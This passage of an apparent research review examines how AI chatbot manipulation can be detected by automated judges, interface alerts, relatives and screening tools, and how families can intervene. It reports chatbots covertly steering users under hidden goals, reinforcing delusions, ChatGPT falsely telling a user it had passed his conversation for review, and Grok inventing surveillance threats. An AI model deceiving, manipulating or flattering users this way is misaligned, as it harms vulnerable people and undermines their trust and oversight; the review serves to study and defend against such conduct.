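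Low agreement between the humans makes the task harder to automate, because developers have no settled set of right answers for training or testing a detector. It also raises a doubt about the plan itself, since a chatbot may plan to use flattery and then write a sentence that most readers would call polite. In a pilot study of 12 people, nobody rejected a tag outright, but they had just read that the sentence was manipulative, so their judgments were not independent.

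An alert based on the chatbot's plan also depends on the operator's cooperation, and an operator who has told the chatbot to steer customers has little reason to show them that plan. A chatbot that flatters users because of its training may have no written plan to do so.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

Even if an alert didn't name the tactic correctly, it could still help a third party by flagging the conversations that changed people's minds. Shen and colleagues tested this with PUPPET, a collection of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a hidden goal, whether that goal was harmful or beneficial, and whether the model had personal details about the user. Participants rated a relevant belief before and after the conversation.

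Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation using instructions from earlier projects on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of persuasiveness did best, but its correlation was still very weak, at 0.137.

The detectors may still have been right about the text. A chatbot can try a crude guilt trip that fails, or change someone's mind with a subtle suggestion that no detector flags. The failed guilt trip still matters to someone worried about process harm. But a company that used these scores to find the users whose beliefs had changed most would be choosing almost at random.

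Asking a model directly to predict how far the person's belief would move worked better. Four models received each conversation and the person's starting belief, and their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

Given those correlations, a reviewer could use the models' predictions to decide which conversations to read first, but the predictions are weak evidence of whether a particular user has been misled. Participants' beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average in one direction or the other, so predicting "no change" for everyone would have been wrong by the same amount. GPT-4o's predictions were wrong by about 14 points on average and the other models' by about 16 or 17. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may predict better.

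Detectors do better when they are given a description of what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues had their small models exert covert influence on chosen topics and answer normally on others, then asked ten larger models to judge the answers. In one test, the judge received a description of the kind of influence that might be present, and in the other, only a general instruction to look for hidden intentions. The table shows results for three of the judges.

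| Judge | Missed cases, told what to look for | False alarms, told what to look for | Missed cases, not told | False alarms, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed about half of the cases, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the normal answers. Some of these false alarms may have been reasonable, because a normal answer can contain influence that the researchers had not planted. The misses are harder to justify, because the researchers had made the influence obvious and confined it to a single answer. Real steering may be subtler and spread over many messages.

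These judges date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. But even a much better model would face some of the same difficulties. Human annotators also disagreed about emotional manipulation, which is vaguer than a false claim to expertise, and a judge that reads only the conversation can't easily spot an omission.

An automated check is therefore more worthwhile when someone has a specific suspicion. "Does this assistant describe one fund more favourably than the others?" is a better question for a second model than "Is this manipulative?" The classifier in the detective game had a similar advantage because it was trained on that one game.

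### How people use automated lie detectors

Even an accurate alert helps only if people take notice of it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, using clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. In its final round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split or steal a prize. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything. Nearly all contestants say they will split, but 46% of those in the clips stole.

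People who watched the clips correctly predicted 53.5% of the choices. An algorithm that used contestants' faces, voices, words and ages, along with the size of the prize, correctly predicted 65.6%. Another 597 participants then watched 20 clips each. Some saw no flags, while others saw flags on four clips, either before or after watching, based on the algorithm's most confident predictions. Three out of four flags were right, but participants did not know this.

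| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "low chance" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "high chance" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct predictions, "low chance" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "high chance" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

The same flags changed people's predictions much more when people saw them before forming an opinion. Participants who saw them afterwards said they mostly relied on the opinion they already had, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found a similar pattern across 13 earlier studies of advice from algorithms. The advice influenced people in all nine studies that gave it before they had made up their minds, but had little effect in the four that gave it afterwards. Those studies covered tasks as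 different as reading medical scans and choosing restaurants to inspect, so timing is only one possible explanation for the difference.

DISARM's notice arrived after three replies and still worked well, but its users had not yet settled on a final answer, and the tags remained for the rest of the conversation. The warning that e-book shoppers received before they started changed their choices much less. An early alert therefore seems to help most when it gives specific information about the case at hand.

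An early alert also does more damage if it is wrong. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied people who received poor advice about who was lying. Their 545 participants read transcripts from an old American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. A random guess would find the honest one a third of the time. After guessing, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

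When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, they switched to its answers about equally often whether it was good or bad. They expected it to be right about 60% of the time. The best AI raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the worst lowered it from about 31% to 26%. Accuracy did not fall among participants who knew how bad the worst AI was.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds because the informed participants started lower, at about 25%, and so had less room to fall. The two groups ended at almost the same level. The better evidence for disclosing an AI's accuracy is that informed participants switched to the least accurate AI's answer for 14% of transcripts, compared with 22% for uninformed participants.

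If people have to ask for a detector, most of those who need it may not use it, and those who do may not question its results. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and others that offered people an algorithm for judging written statements about weekend plans. The algorithm was right 67% of the time. Only a minority chose to use it, and they almost always accepted its verdict.

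### Warning fatigue and general distrust

People get used to warnings. In the pilot study for DISARM, participants found a constantly visible panel of alerts overwhelming and rarely used it, and some expected repeated warnings to become a burden. Smith and colleagues connect these complaints to habituation, in which people stop noticing a familiar warning, and to reactance, in which people resist what they feel threatens their freedom to choose. They kept one compulsory notice, delayed it until users had time to read the reply, and made everything else optional.

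This compromise worked for a single conversation. Nobody knows whether people would still read the tags after a month, and the pilot study involved only 12 people, all aged 35 or under. Users would probably start ignoring a detector much sooner if it raised as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4 did in the open-ended test, because they would soon see it flag ordinary answers.

Warnings can also make people distrust AI in general. After the experiment, both groups trusted AI assistants less than before. By then, everyone had learned that their chatbot had manipulated them, so the alerts were not the main cause. But belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the alerts.

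Some loss of trust may be reasonable after someone encounters a manipulative chatbot. It becomes harmful if they then ignore a different assistant's sound advice to see a doctor. Research on human lies gives little reason to think that general distrust would help them tell good advisers from bad ones.

### What makes an alert useful

DISARM's success and the weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels suggest that an alert should identify the sentence at issue and explain which way it pushes the reader, but nobody has tested this directly. One experiment measured beliefs and the other measured choices, which makes them hard to compare. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only together, so a plain notice might have achieved much of the effect on its own.

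Showing people unbiased advice for comparison should also help. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Even then, this happened only when each piece of advice was labeled as biased or unbiased, the bias was obvious, and both pieces arrived at the same time. An AI interface could easily meet the last condition by placing a neutral model's answer beside the original, but somebody would still have to establish that the second model was neutral.

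An alert from an outside source removes a chatbot operator's control over what the user learns, whereas an outside warning about a doctor helps by sparing the patient embarrassment. But outsiders usually have less information than the operator, so the people with the best motive to warn the user often have the weakest evidence. They can be open about this by reporting how often their alerts are right and showing the passage that prompted each one, so that the user can check it.

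Finally, an alert has to give the user something to do. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which keeps people talking to a manipulative chatbot because the warnings make it feel safe. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show how many would have left sooner. For a serious decision, a button that opens a conversation with another assistant, or gives the number of a human adviser, may protect the user better than a more detailed explanation of the tactic.

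## What can relatives, friends and advisers notice from outside the conversation?

Relatives, friends and professional advisers rarely have access to the conversation, which an automated alert needs, so they usually have to start from how the person behaves. A person may act normally while a chatbot gives them harmful advice, or may become secretive or start spending heavily for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

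### What families saw and what they missed

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed. She had moved in with them, and they had helped her find a therapist and doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. But her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal. According to Scripps News, she had told her family she was not at risk of harming herself.

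The daughter had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist. Her mother had noticed her on her phone in the mornings but did not suspect she was spending hours talking to a chatbot. After her daughter's death, the mother searched her daughter's text messages, search history and journals. Months later, the daughter's best friend asked to see the daughter's laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

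The family could reasonably attribute what they saw to their daughter's job search. Most of her ChatGPT log was also ordinary, including recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. ChatGPT advised her to get professional help and gave her a crisis line number, so this is not a clear case of manipulation. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from confiding in people, but has also said that nobody can know.

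When a chatbot feeds a delusion, people close to the user often see much more than the user does. In *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, Harrison Dupré reports on a woman whose fiancé turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" when their relationship was in trouble. He talked to it for hours a day, lost sleep, had violent mood swings and eventually attacked her. She knew about the chatbot because he sent her screenshots in which it diagnosed her with personality disorders.

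Parents may notice a change in behaviour without knowing its cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose medicine did not seem to be working. A chatbot had been encouraging him to skip doses. His parents noticed that he had become secretive and spent most evenings alone with the chatbot, and a peer-support worker he trusted confirmed how heavily he used it.

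The conversation may also start long before the behaviour changes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they took away her phone, they found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot, going back three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also been drinking energy drinks, probably had a viral infection, and was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several.

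The largest collection of such accounts is *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 about themselves. The other 90 came from people who knew a user, mainly close relatives and partners, with only eight from friends. Clinicians read each report and recorded what it mentioned.

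| Mentioned in the report | Users' own reports | Reports by relatives, partners and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Use for most of the day or overnight | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

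Relatives mostly described changes in the person, while users more often described what the chatbot had done. Part of this difference arises because the relatives' form asked directly about isolation and belief in a conscious AI, but not about what the chatbot had said. The two groups were also describing different people. Relatives may report only the most conspicuous cases, and someone who has lost insight is unlikely to report it.

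Everyone in the collection had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. A worried relative therefore can't use the percentages to estimate the chance that an isolated, heavy chatbot user is in trouble, which would require knowing how many such users are fine.

### What each sign is worth

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest that clinicians ask about signs such as secrecy, hours of daily use and reliance on a chatbot for emotional support. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, because people have always kept their health and relationships private, and a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has a good reason not to tell him. A person who used to discuss their finances openly and suddenly stops gives more cause for concern than one who never did. Openness doesn't guarantee safety either, as the fiancé's screenshots show.

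Withdrawal from other people appeared in most of the relatives' reports, but loneliness can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. Companionship was the most common reason for use that Morrin and colleagues recorded. Isolated people may also be easier to exploit. Lichtenberg (2020), in *Validation and Implementation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Scales*, cites research on older Americans in which 14% of those with the most depression and the least satisfying social lives reported fraud, compared with 4.1% of the rest. The withdrawal a relative notices may therefore reflect grief, depression, a chatbot's influence, or all three.

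*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds disturbed sleep, compulsive use and a narrowing of attention to the chatbot, and notes that these may come before a more obvious crisis. Illness and drugs can cause some of the same changes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. They attribute his mania to a substance. If his family had blamed only the chatbot, they could have delayed his treatment.

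The evidence on haste comes mainly from work on human manipulators, who often rush people so that they have no time to consult anyone. But some deadlines are real, such as the expiry date of a mortgage offer. A relative can usually check that date with the lender, which is easier than judging whether the mortgage is a good one.

A bank or a relative can see unusual spending more easily than a change in beliefs. Relatives mentioned financial loss in about 12% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. But good advice also changes what people do with their money, so a retired man who moves his savings out of an expensive fund on a chatbot's advice will look just as unusual as one who moves them into it. And much harmful steering would look normal. Nobody reviewing the index-fund savers' payments would have noticed anything odd about those who chose the worse product.

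Steps that are hard to reverse, such as signing over a house, resigning from a job or stopping a medicine, give a third party a reason to look sooner, because a mistake would do serious harm. They are weak evidence that anyone has manipulated the person, since people also sell houses after years of thought.

Quoting an AI as an authority shows that someone relies on it, not that the AI is wrong. Many people mention a chatbot as they would a newspaper, which gives the listener a claim to check. It is more worrying when the person can give no other reason for a decision, or treats the AI's answer as proof against someone who was there. The fiancé did the latter when he asked his partner why ChatGPT would say such things about her if they weren't true.

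In *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, family members who knew more about AI took on more of the work of checking AI-generated content. One participant worried that an older relative accepted AI-generated religious content without verifying it. Younger family members described themselves as more cautious, but the interviews could not establish that they were better judges.

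### Screening tools made for human influence

Professionals who investigate the abuse of older people have turned signs like these into questionnaires. The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) helps staff of adult protective services, the American agencies that investigate such abuse. Undue influence is the legal idea that a decision may be set aside because another party improperly dominated the person who made it. California's definition requires excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Staff tick items under four headings:

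- **The client's vulnerability:** for example, poor health, memory problems, dependence on others, grief, fear or isolation.
- **The influencer's power:** for example, a family tie, a caring role, professional standing, control of the client's money or access to private information.
- **Tactics:** for example, promising riches, falsely claiming expertise, controlling information, creating distrust of others, replacing the client's usual doctors or lawyers, or rushing decisions in secret.
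- **Unfair outcomes:** for example, lost money or property, excessive gifts, a changed will or loss of control over bank accounts.

The tool has no score or cut-off. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it through focus groups with 33 protective-services staff, a pilot with 15, and interviews with experts and administrators. This process can show whether staff find the questions sensible, but not how often staff who use them reach the right conclusion.

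Applying the tool to a chatbot is an inference, and only some of its items fit. A chatbot can claim expertise, promise wealth or encourage distrust of a spouse, but it can't move into the client's home or withhold food. It also holds none of the positions of power on the list, although a user may trust it as they would a doctor. If the steering comes from sycophancy, there may be no person who benefits for staff to identify.

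The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg developed questionnaires that focus on a particular financial decision. The shortest asks an older person ten questions:

1. What decision are you making?
2. Was it your idea, or did someone suggest it or come with you?
3. What is its purpose?
4. What is your main financial goal?
5. How will it affect you now and later?
6. How much risk does it involve?
7. Who else might it harm?
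8. Who benefits most?
9. Does it change gifts or bequests you had planned?
10. How far have you discussed it with anyone?

The interviewer records each answer and what they believe the correct answer is. Seven of the questions count towards a risk score. In one romance-scam case, a man said his decision carried little risk and mainly benefited himself. The interviewer disagreed, noting that his monthly spending had more than doubled since he met the woman.

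Lichtenberg, Teresi and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability and Validity of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Screening Scale*, tested the questions on 213 older adults. At the recommended cut-off, the score flagged about 84% of the people whose decision-making worried the professional who interviewed them, and about 7% of the others. The paper reports a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, but the columns in its results table appear to be mislabelled. The figures under "sensitivity" (the hit rate) generally rise as the cut-off becomes stricter, which a real hit rate cannot do.

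Professionals had concerns about 37% of the people in this sample. In a group of 1,000 older adults of whom only 50 had impaired judgement, the same error rates would produce about 42 correct flags and 64 false ones. A family that used the questions on every decision a parent made would have a similar problem with false flags.

A more basic weakness is that the same professional asked the questions and gave the overall judgement used to test the score. The score and the judgement agree, but both could be wrong. *Cross-validation of the screening scale in an adult protective services sample* (Campbell, Gross and Lichtenberg, 2019) tested the scale on another 105 people, again comparing it with staff ratings. Exploitation is uncommon and victims often don't report it (Weissberger, Engel and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*),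 so better evidence is hard to collect.

### Questions for family and friends

Lichtenberg's Family & Friends Interview has 14 questions for someone who knows the older person. It covers:

- what the decision is, whose idea it was, and how risky and harmful it may be
- who manages the person's money, how satisfied they are with their finances, and whether they regularly support anyone
- whether they seem distressed about financial decisions or regret this one
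- whether their memory or reasoning about money has worsened in the past year
- whether others who know them well would call the decision unusual
- whether they have come to rely on one person for all financial decisions
- whether anyone has taken their money without permission, or is likely to want to

*Integrating Improved Assessments of Financial Judgment* (Lichtenberg, 2018) describes a test of an interview with 150 informants, who had known the older person for nearly 43 years on average. If you picked at random one informant who was worried about exploitation and one who wasn't, the worried one would have the higher interview score 80.6% of the time. The test did not establish whether anyone had exploited the older people, so a high score from a relative with an unfounded fear could count as a success.

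These questions were written to identify influence by other people. Someone who relies on a chatbot could truthfully answer that nobody suggested the decision and that they don't depend on any one person. A relative or adviser who uses the questions should therefore ask explicitly about AI systems.

Lichtenberg also distinguishes an authentic decision from a good one. Older adults, like everyone else, have the right to make poor financial choices, as long as the choice is really theirs. A daughter who thinks her father has bought a bad investment still has to find out whether he understood it and what persuaded him.

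Training may make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. In *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014) had 154 students in medicine, social work and related fields judge short descriptions of possible abuse. About half were then trained online in how experienced professionals weigh the facts, particularly the type of financial problem and the older person's mental capacity. Both groups then judged new cases.

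| | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 67% | 85% | 41% | 44% |
| Untrained students | 69% | 69% | 44% | 33% |

The trained students caught more of the abuse in the second set but raised more false alarms than the untrained students. The groups scored 0.76 and 0.75 for telling abuse from other cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Harries and colleagues think the extra false alarms may be worth it because so much abuse goes unreported. This study also had no independent way to confirm abuse, so it counted a case as abuse if 33 experienced professionals were unusually sure that it was.

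### Why people who notice may say nothing

Even people who notice a worrying change may keep it to themselves. Researchers have studied this among friends and relatives of people drawn to violent extremism, which is much more dangerous than most AI advice. Williams, Horgan and Evans (2015) found evidence that friends may notice early signs before relatives, clergy or school counsellors do. Participants' main reason for not contacting a prevention service was fear of what would happen afterwards. The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers considered the work exploratory and recommended giving friends support and reassurance.

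CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls reporting by people close to a suspect a "critical blind spot" in prevention policy. Many relatives and friends contact the authorities only as a last resort, according to Police Professional's *Close calls*. In one case it describes, counter-terrorism police learned of a man's plans to join the fighting in Syria only because his family reported them, and by then he had reached Turkey.

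Relatives of chatbot users have less reason to fear the police, so they may be less hesitant. But speaking up can still damage the relationship, and they may feel foolish if the advice turns out to be sound or not know whom to tell. Professionals have similar worries. Harries and colleagues note that professionals can be reprimanded or lose a client's trust over a mistaken allegation, and that reporting a carer can disrupt the older person's support. Reporting a chatbot could likewise take away something a lonely person values.

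### Getting and reading the conversation

The transcript is the best evidence of what the AI said. The user normally has it, and the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy. Parents can take a 13-year-old's phone, but relatives of an adult usually depend on the adult to share the conversation. Doctors have the same problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of AI, notes that some people disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it.

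A user who shares the conversation may send only the parts that support their view. A screenshot can show what the AI said but leave out the question that led to it. The order of messages matters because the user may have spent an hour asking for the answer they eventually got. A third party should ask to keep a copy before anyone clears the history. The treatment plan for the 19-year-old included deleting his old chats, which may have helped him but would also have removed the record.

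A long transcript can reveal a pattern that no single reply shows. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Users asked "am I crazy?" and treated each reassurance as further proof. The AI treated technical glitches, coincidences and other everyday events as evidence, and rarely challenged the story. A relative could check, without any training, whether the AI ever disagreed and whether the claims grew larger as the conversation went on.

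It is less clear whether outsiders can recognise subtler steering. In the PUPPET project, two trained readers rated a small sample of conversations from 1 to 5 on how strongly the AI pursued a hidden goal. Their ratings averaged 4.5 when the AI had such a goal and 1.4 when it did not. Shen and colleagues report that, even though the readers knew what to look for, they gave the same manipulation score to only 6 of 17 conversations. Their ratings were still moderately consistent overall.

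Readers with less preparation agree less with each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people looked for persuasion, deception and similar tactics in conversations between AI systems. When two people read the same conversation, they gave the same yes-or-no answer 68% of the time, a kappa of only 0.27. In *CogManip* (2026), people rating 1,680 AI dialogues used the scale so differently that the researchers had to standardise each person's scores before analysing them.

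Some tactics are easier to spot than others. The five students who labelled conversations between several people for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but struggled with denial and feigned innocence. These conversations weren't AI advice, but if the same holds for chatbots, a relative will notice one that insults the user's friends sooner than one that politely denies favouring a product.

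There seems to be no study in which users and outside readers judged the same AI conversations. The trained readers' success suggests that outsiders could do better than the e-book shoppers, most of whom suspected nothing, but those were different people doing a different task. An outsider can read the whole exchange and has not been flattered by it, but the user knows their circumstances and may see that a reply that looks pushy was a response to a direct request. In research on human lies, onlookers were more suspicious than the people in the conversation but hardly more accurate.

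### What a third party needs to know

The transcript alone may not be enough to tell whether an AI steered someone. It records what the AI recommended, but it may not include the reason for the recommendation or the alternatives.

| Information | Who is likely to hold it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | The user and possibly the AI company | What the AI said, and what the user asked for |
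| Who runs and pays for the system | The operator, with some details in its public terms | Who gains if the user follows the advice |
| The system's instructions | The operator, or the user if they wrote their own | Whether somebody told the AI to favour an option |
| The options left out | An independent adviser, price lists or official guidance | Whether a better choice was available |
| The person's earlier wishes | The person, relatives, a lawyer or a doctor | Whether the decision departs from settled aims |

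A relative can usually investigate the last two without the company's help. For example, a will or an old savings plan can show what the person wanted before. The California tool and Lichtenberg's questions both cover changes to earlier plans. People are entitled to change their minds, so a new choice is only a reason to ask what changed.

The operator's instructions are the hardest item to get. Asking the chatbot for them is unreliable because the operator may have told it to keep them secret. A third party may therefore never learn why the AI omitted a better option, but can still show that option to the user.

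### Checking the advice in a fresh conversation

One simple check is to ask the same question in a new conversation, either with another system or with the same one with its memory switched off. Morrin and colleagues point to research suggesting that chatbots' safeguards can weaken during long exchanges. Starting again removes that history and everything the AI has learned about what the user wants to hear. There seems to be no published test of how often this check catches bad advice.

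A third party who asks a chatbot for a second opinion should leave out the first answer. They should also ask several times, because a model's answers vary. If the new answers consistently differ from the old one, the third party should find out why. The user may have mentioned an illness or a debt that the third party didn't know about, in which case the original advice could be better.

In a dispute between two people, it may help to tell a chatbot the story from the other side. The woman whose fiancé kept sending her ChatGPT's diagnoses could have described the same arguments to a fresh chatbot from her point of view. If it took her side as firmly as the first had taken his, that would suggest that the chatbots were agreeing with whoever was typing. This comparison would not show who was right, and showing the result to a partner who has become violent could be dangerous.

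## How can someone intervene with a person who trusts the AI?

A relative who finds a serious mistake in a chatbot's advice still has to persuade the person who trusts it. Evidence may not be enough, as some families of fraud victims have found. AARP's *It Can Be Agony When a Loved One Is a Scam Victim* describes April Helm, an American journalist whose widowed mother fell in love online with a supposed diamond magnate. Helm showed her mother evidence that the man was lying, asked other relatives to step in, interviewed her on a podcast about scams and arranged a visit from federal law enforcement. Her mother still would not admit that it was a scam, and lost $350,000.

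### Why people reject a correct warning

One reason is reactance. A father who hears "you can't do that with your pension" may start defending his right to decide and stop thinking about the pension. The evidence from AI users is indirect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot presented only facts, framed around particular values. When those values clashed with participants' stance on a policy, some said they had become more committed to their stance. The researchers attribute this to a threat to people's values, which is similar to reactance but not the same. The challenge also came from a chatbot, so we can only infer that people would respond to a relative in the same way.

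Fraud victims show how people can become committed to earlier decisions. The FINRA Foundation's *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021) draws on interviews with eight victims and people close to victims. One woman said that the longer her husband's sweepstakes scam went on, the more determined he became to prove the family wrong. He had already planned to spend the winnings on his grandchildren's education and on charity. The gerontologist Marti DeLiema told AARP that victims who accept the truth also have to accept that their money and time are gone. Someone who is only considering a chatbot's advice has less to defend, so relatives have good reason to speak up early.

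Shame keeps victims from asking for help. Romance scam victims who confide in others often meet anger or reproach, according to *Love as Bait*, a research review by Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025). Clinicians interviewed for *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* described one client who was too embarrassed to involve his son, and another who became so agitated that the clinician had to change the subject. A brain injury can make anger harder to control, so other victims may react less strongly.

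The adviser, whether a person or a chatbot, can also respond to a warning. One romance-scam victim told the FINRA Foundation's researchers that the scammer said he would be embarrassed if her family knew she had lent him money. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which for nearly a month had encouraged his delusions of saving the world. When Brooks realised this and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT said it would pass the conversation on for review. Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT falsely said it was.

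SAN's *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for 'war'* recounts a BBC interview with Adam Hourican, a Grok user in Northern Ireland. The chatbot told him that its developer had him under surveillance and that people were coming to kill him. It urged him to play its warning to the police and said it didn't care if they thought the warning was a hallucination, so anyone who doubted the story would have been doing what Grok had predicted. Hourican had also looked up the employees and the surveillance company that Grok named, and finding that they were real made the false story more convincing.

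A chatbot can turn the user against the person giving the warning, as ChatGPT did when it diagnosed a man's fiancée with personality disorders. People reported cases like this one because they went badly wrong, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

### Training relatives to avoid confrontation

The best-tested way for relatives to influence an adult who refuses help comes from addiction treatment. Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) teaches relatives to look after themselves, support the person's sober activities and encourage the person to seek treatment. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* explains that CRAFT does not pressure the person. Relatives learn to identify what sets off the drinking, what the drinker gets from it and how they themselves may unintentionally keep it going. They also learn to recognise early signs of violence.

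In a 1999 trial described by Psychiatric Times, researchers randomly assigned relatives of problem drinkers to up to 12 hours of CRAFT, the Johnson Institute intervention, or preparation for Al-Anon. In the Johnson Institute intervention, the people close to a drinker gather to confront them. Al-Anon is a support group that mainly helps relatives cope. The Carlat Report describes a 2002 trial that compared CRAFT with a similar support-group programme, and Cadence Online's *Success Rates in Engaging Treatment Resistant Substance Abusers by Concerned Significant Others* lists its results. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, tested a shorter version of CRAFT in 18 public treatment centres in Denmark.

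| Trial | Entered treatment after relatives had CRAFT | Entered treatment after relatives had an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, 130 relatives | 64% | 30% (confrontation), 13% (Al-Anon) |
| 2002, 90 relatives | 67% | 29% (support-group programme) |
| Denmark, 249 relatives | 29% | 15% (self-help material only) |

The Danish result is the least impressive, but it may be the most realistic because the centres' ordinary staff delivered the training. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only 60% of the relatives answered the three-month follow-up. Hellum and colleagues also cite a review of 11 studies in which CRAFT was about twice as effective as the alternatives. In the studies of gambling, however, fewer than 25% of gamblers entered treatment. Gambling is probably the closest of these problems to a risky investment recommended by a chatbot, so a family should expect a rate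 closer to that figure than to 64%.

The comparison with addiction has limits. The FINRA Foundation's researchers at first expected chronic fraud victims to resemble addicts, but came to think that victims are less aware that they have a problem. Someone who trusts a chatbot may be similarly unaware. Entering treatment also has no obvious equivalent here, though agreeing to see an independent adviser comes close. CRAFT therefore supports avoiding a confrontation, but a family can't use it to estimate their chances of success.

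### What families have tried against fraud and cults

Almost all the evidence on relatives' attempts to stop romance and investment fraud is testimony. Helm's efforts failed, and so did those of a Kansas man whose father sent nearly everything in his bank account to people who said he had won $1 million. In *Family of romance scam victim holds an intervention*, an episode of the podcast Scammer Stories, a family got through by confronting the victim together, although they had also tried other approaches. Nobody knows how many similar confrontations failed.

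Relatives often intervene late. Some victims keep a scam secret because they want to surprise their family with the money they expect to make, according to the FINRA Foundation's interviews. When the family finds out, disbelief quickly turns into a fight, which can permanently end communication.

Taking control can also strain the relationship, and it may not work. A clinician in the brain-injury research described a mother who began checking her son's bank statements, and said that her loss of trust in him had the biggest impact. Helm told AARP that some families she knew of had obtained powers of attorney or monitored all of a victim's internet use, but that the victims still found ways to continue.

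In a survey of people whom scammers had targeted, *Exposed to Scams* (2019) found that 51% of those who reported that a cashier, bank teller or other third party had stepped in avoided losing money. This is encouraging, but we can't say how much of it was due to the intervention without knowing how similar people fared when nobody stepped in.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some American families of people in cults and other high-control groups hired "deprogrammers", who held adult members against their will and argued with them. This led to lawsuits and criminal charges, and counsellors moved toward meetings that the member agrees to attend. Evidence about both methods comes mostly from former members and their counsellors. These accounts leave out people who stayed and many who left without help, so we can take ideas from them but cannot tell what works.

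### Correcting a false belief with specific evidence

Experiments on conspiracy theories give much more reason to hope that evidence can change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. They explained why they believed it, and the AI answered those particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

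Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the AI conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on special respect for machines.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see what made it work. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their initial ratings averaged about 81.

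| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
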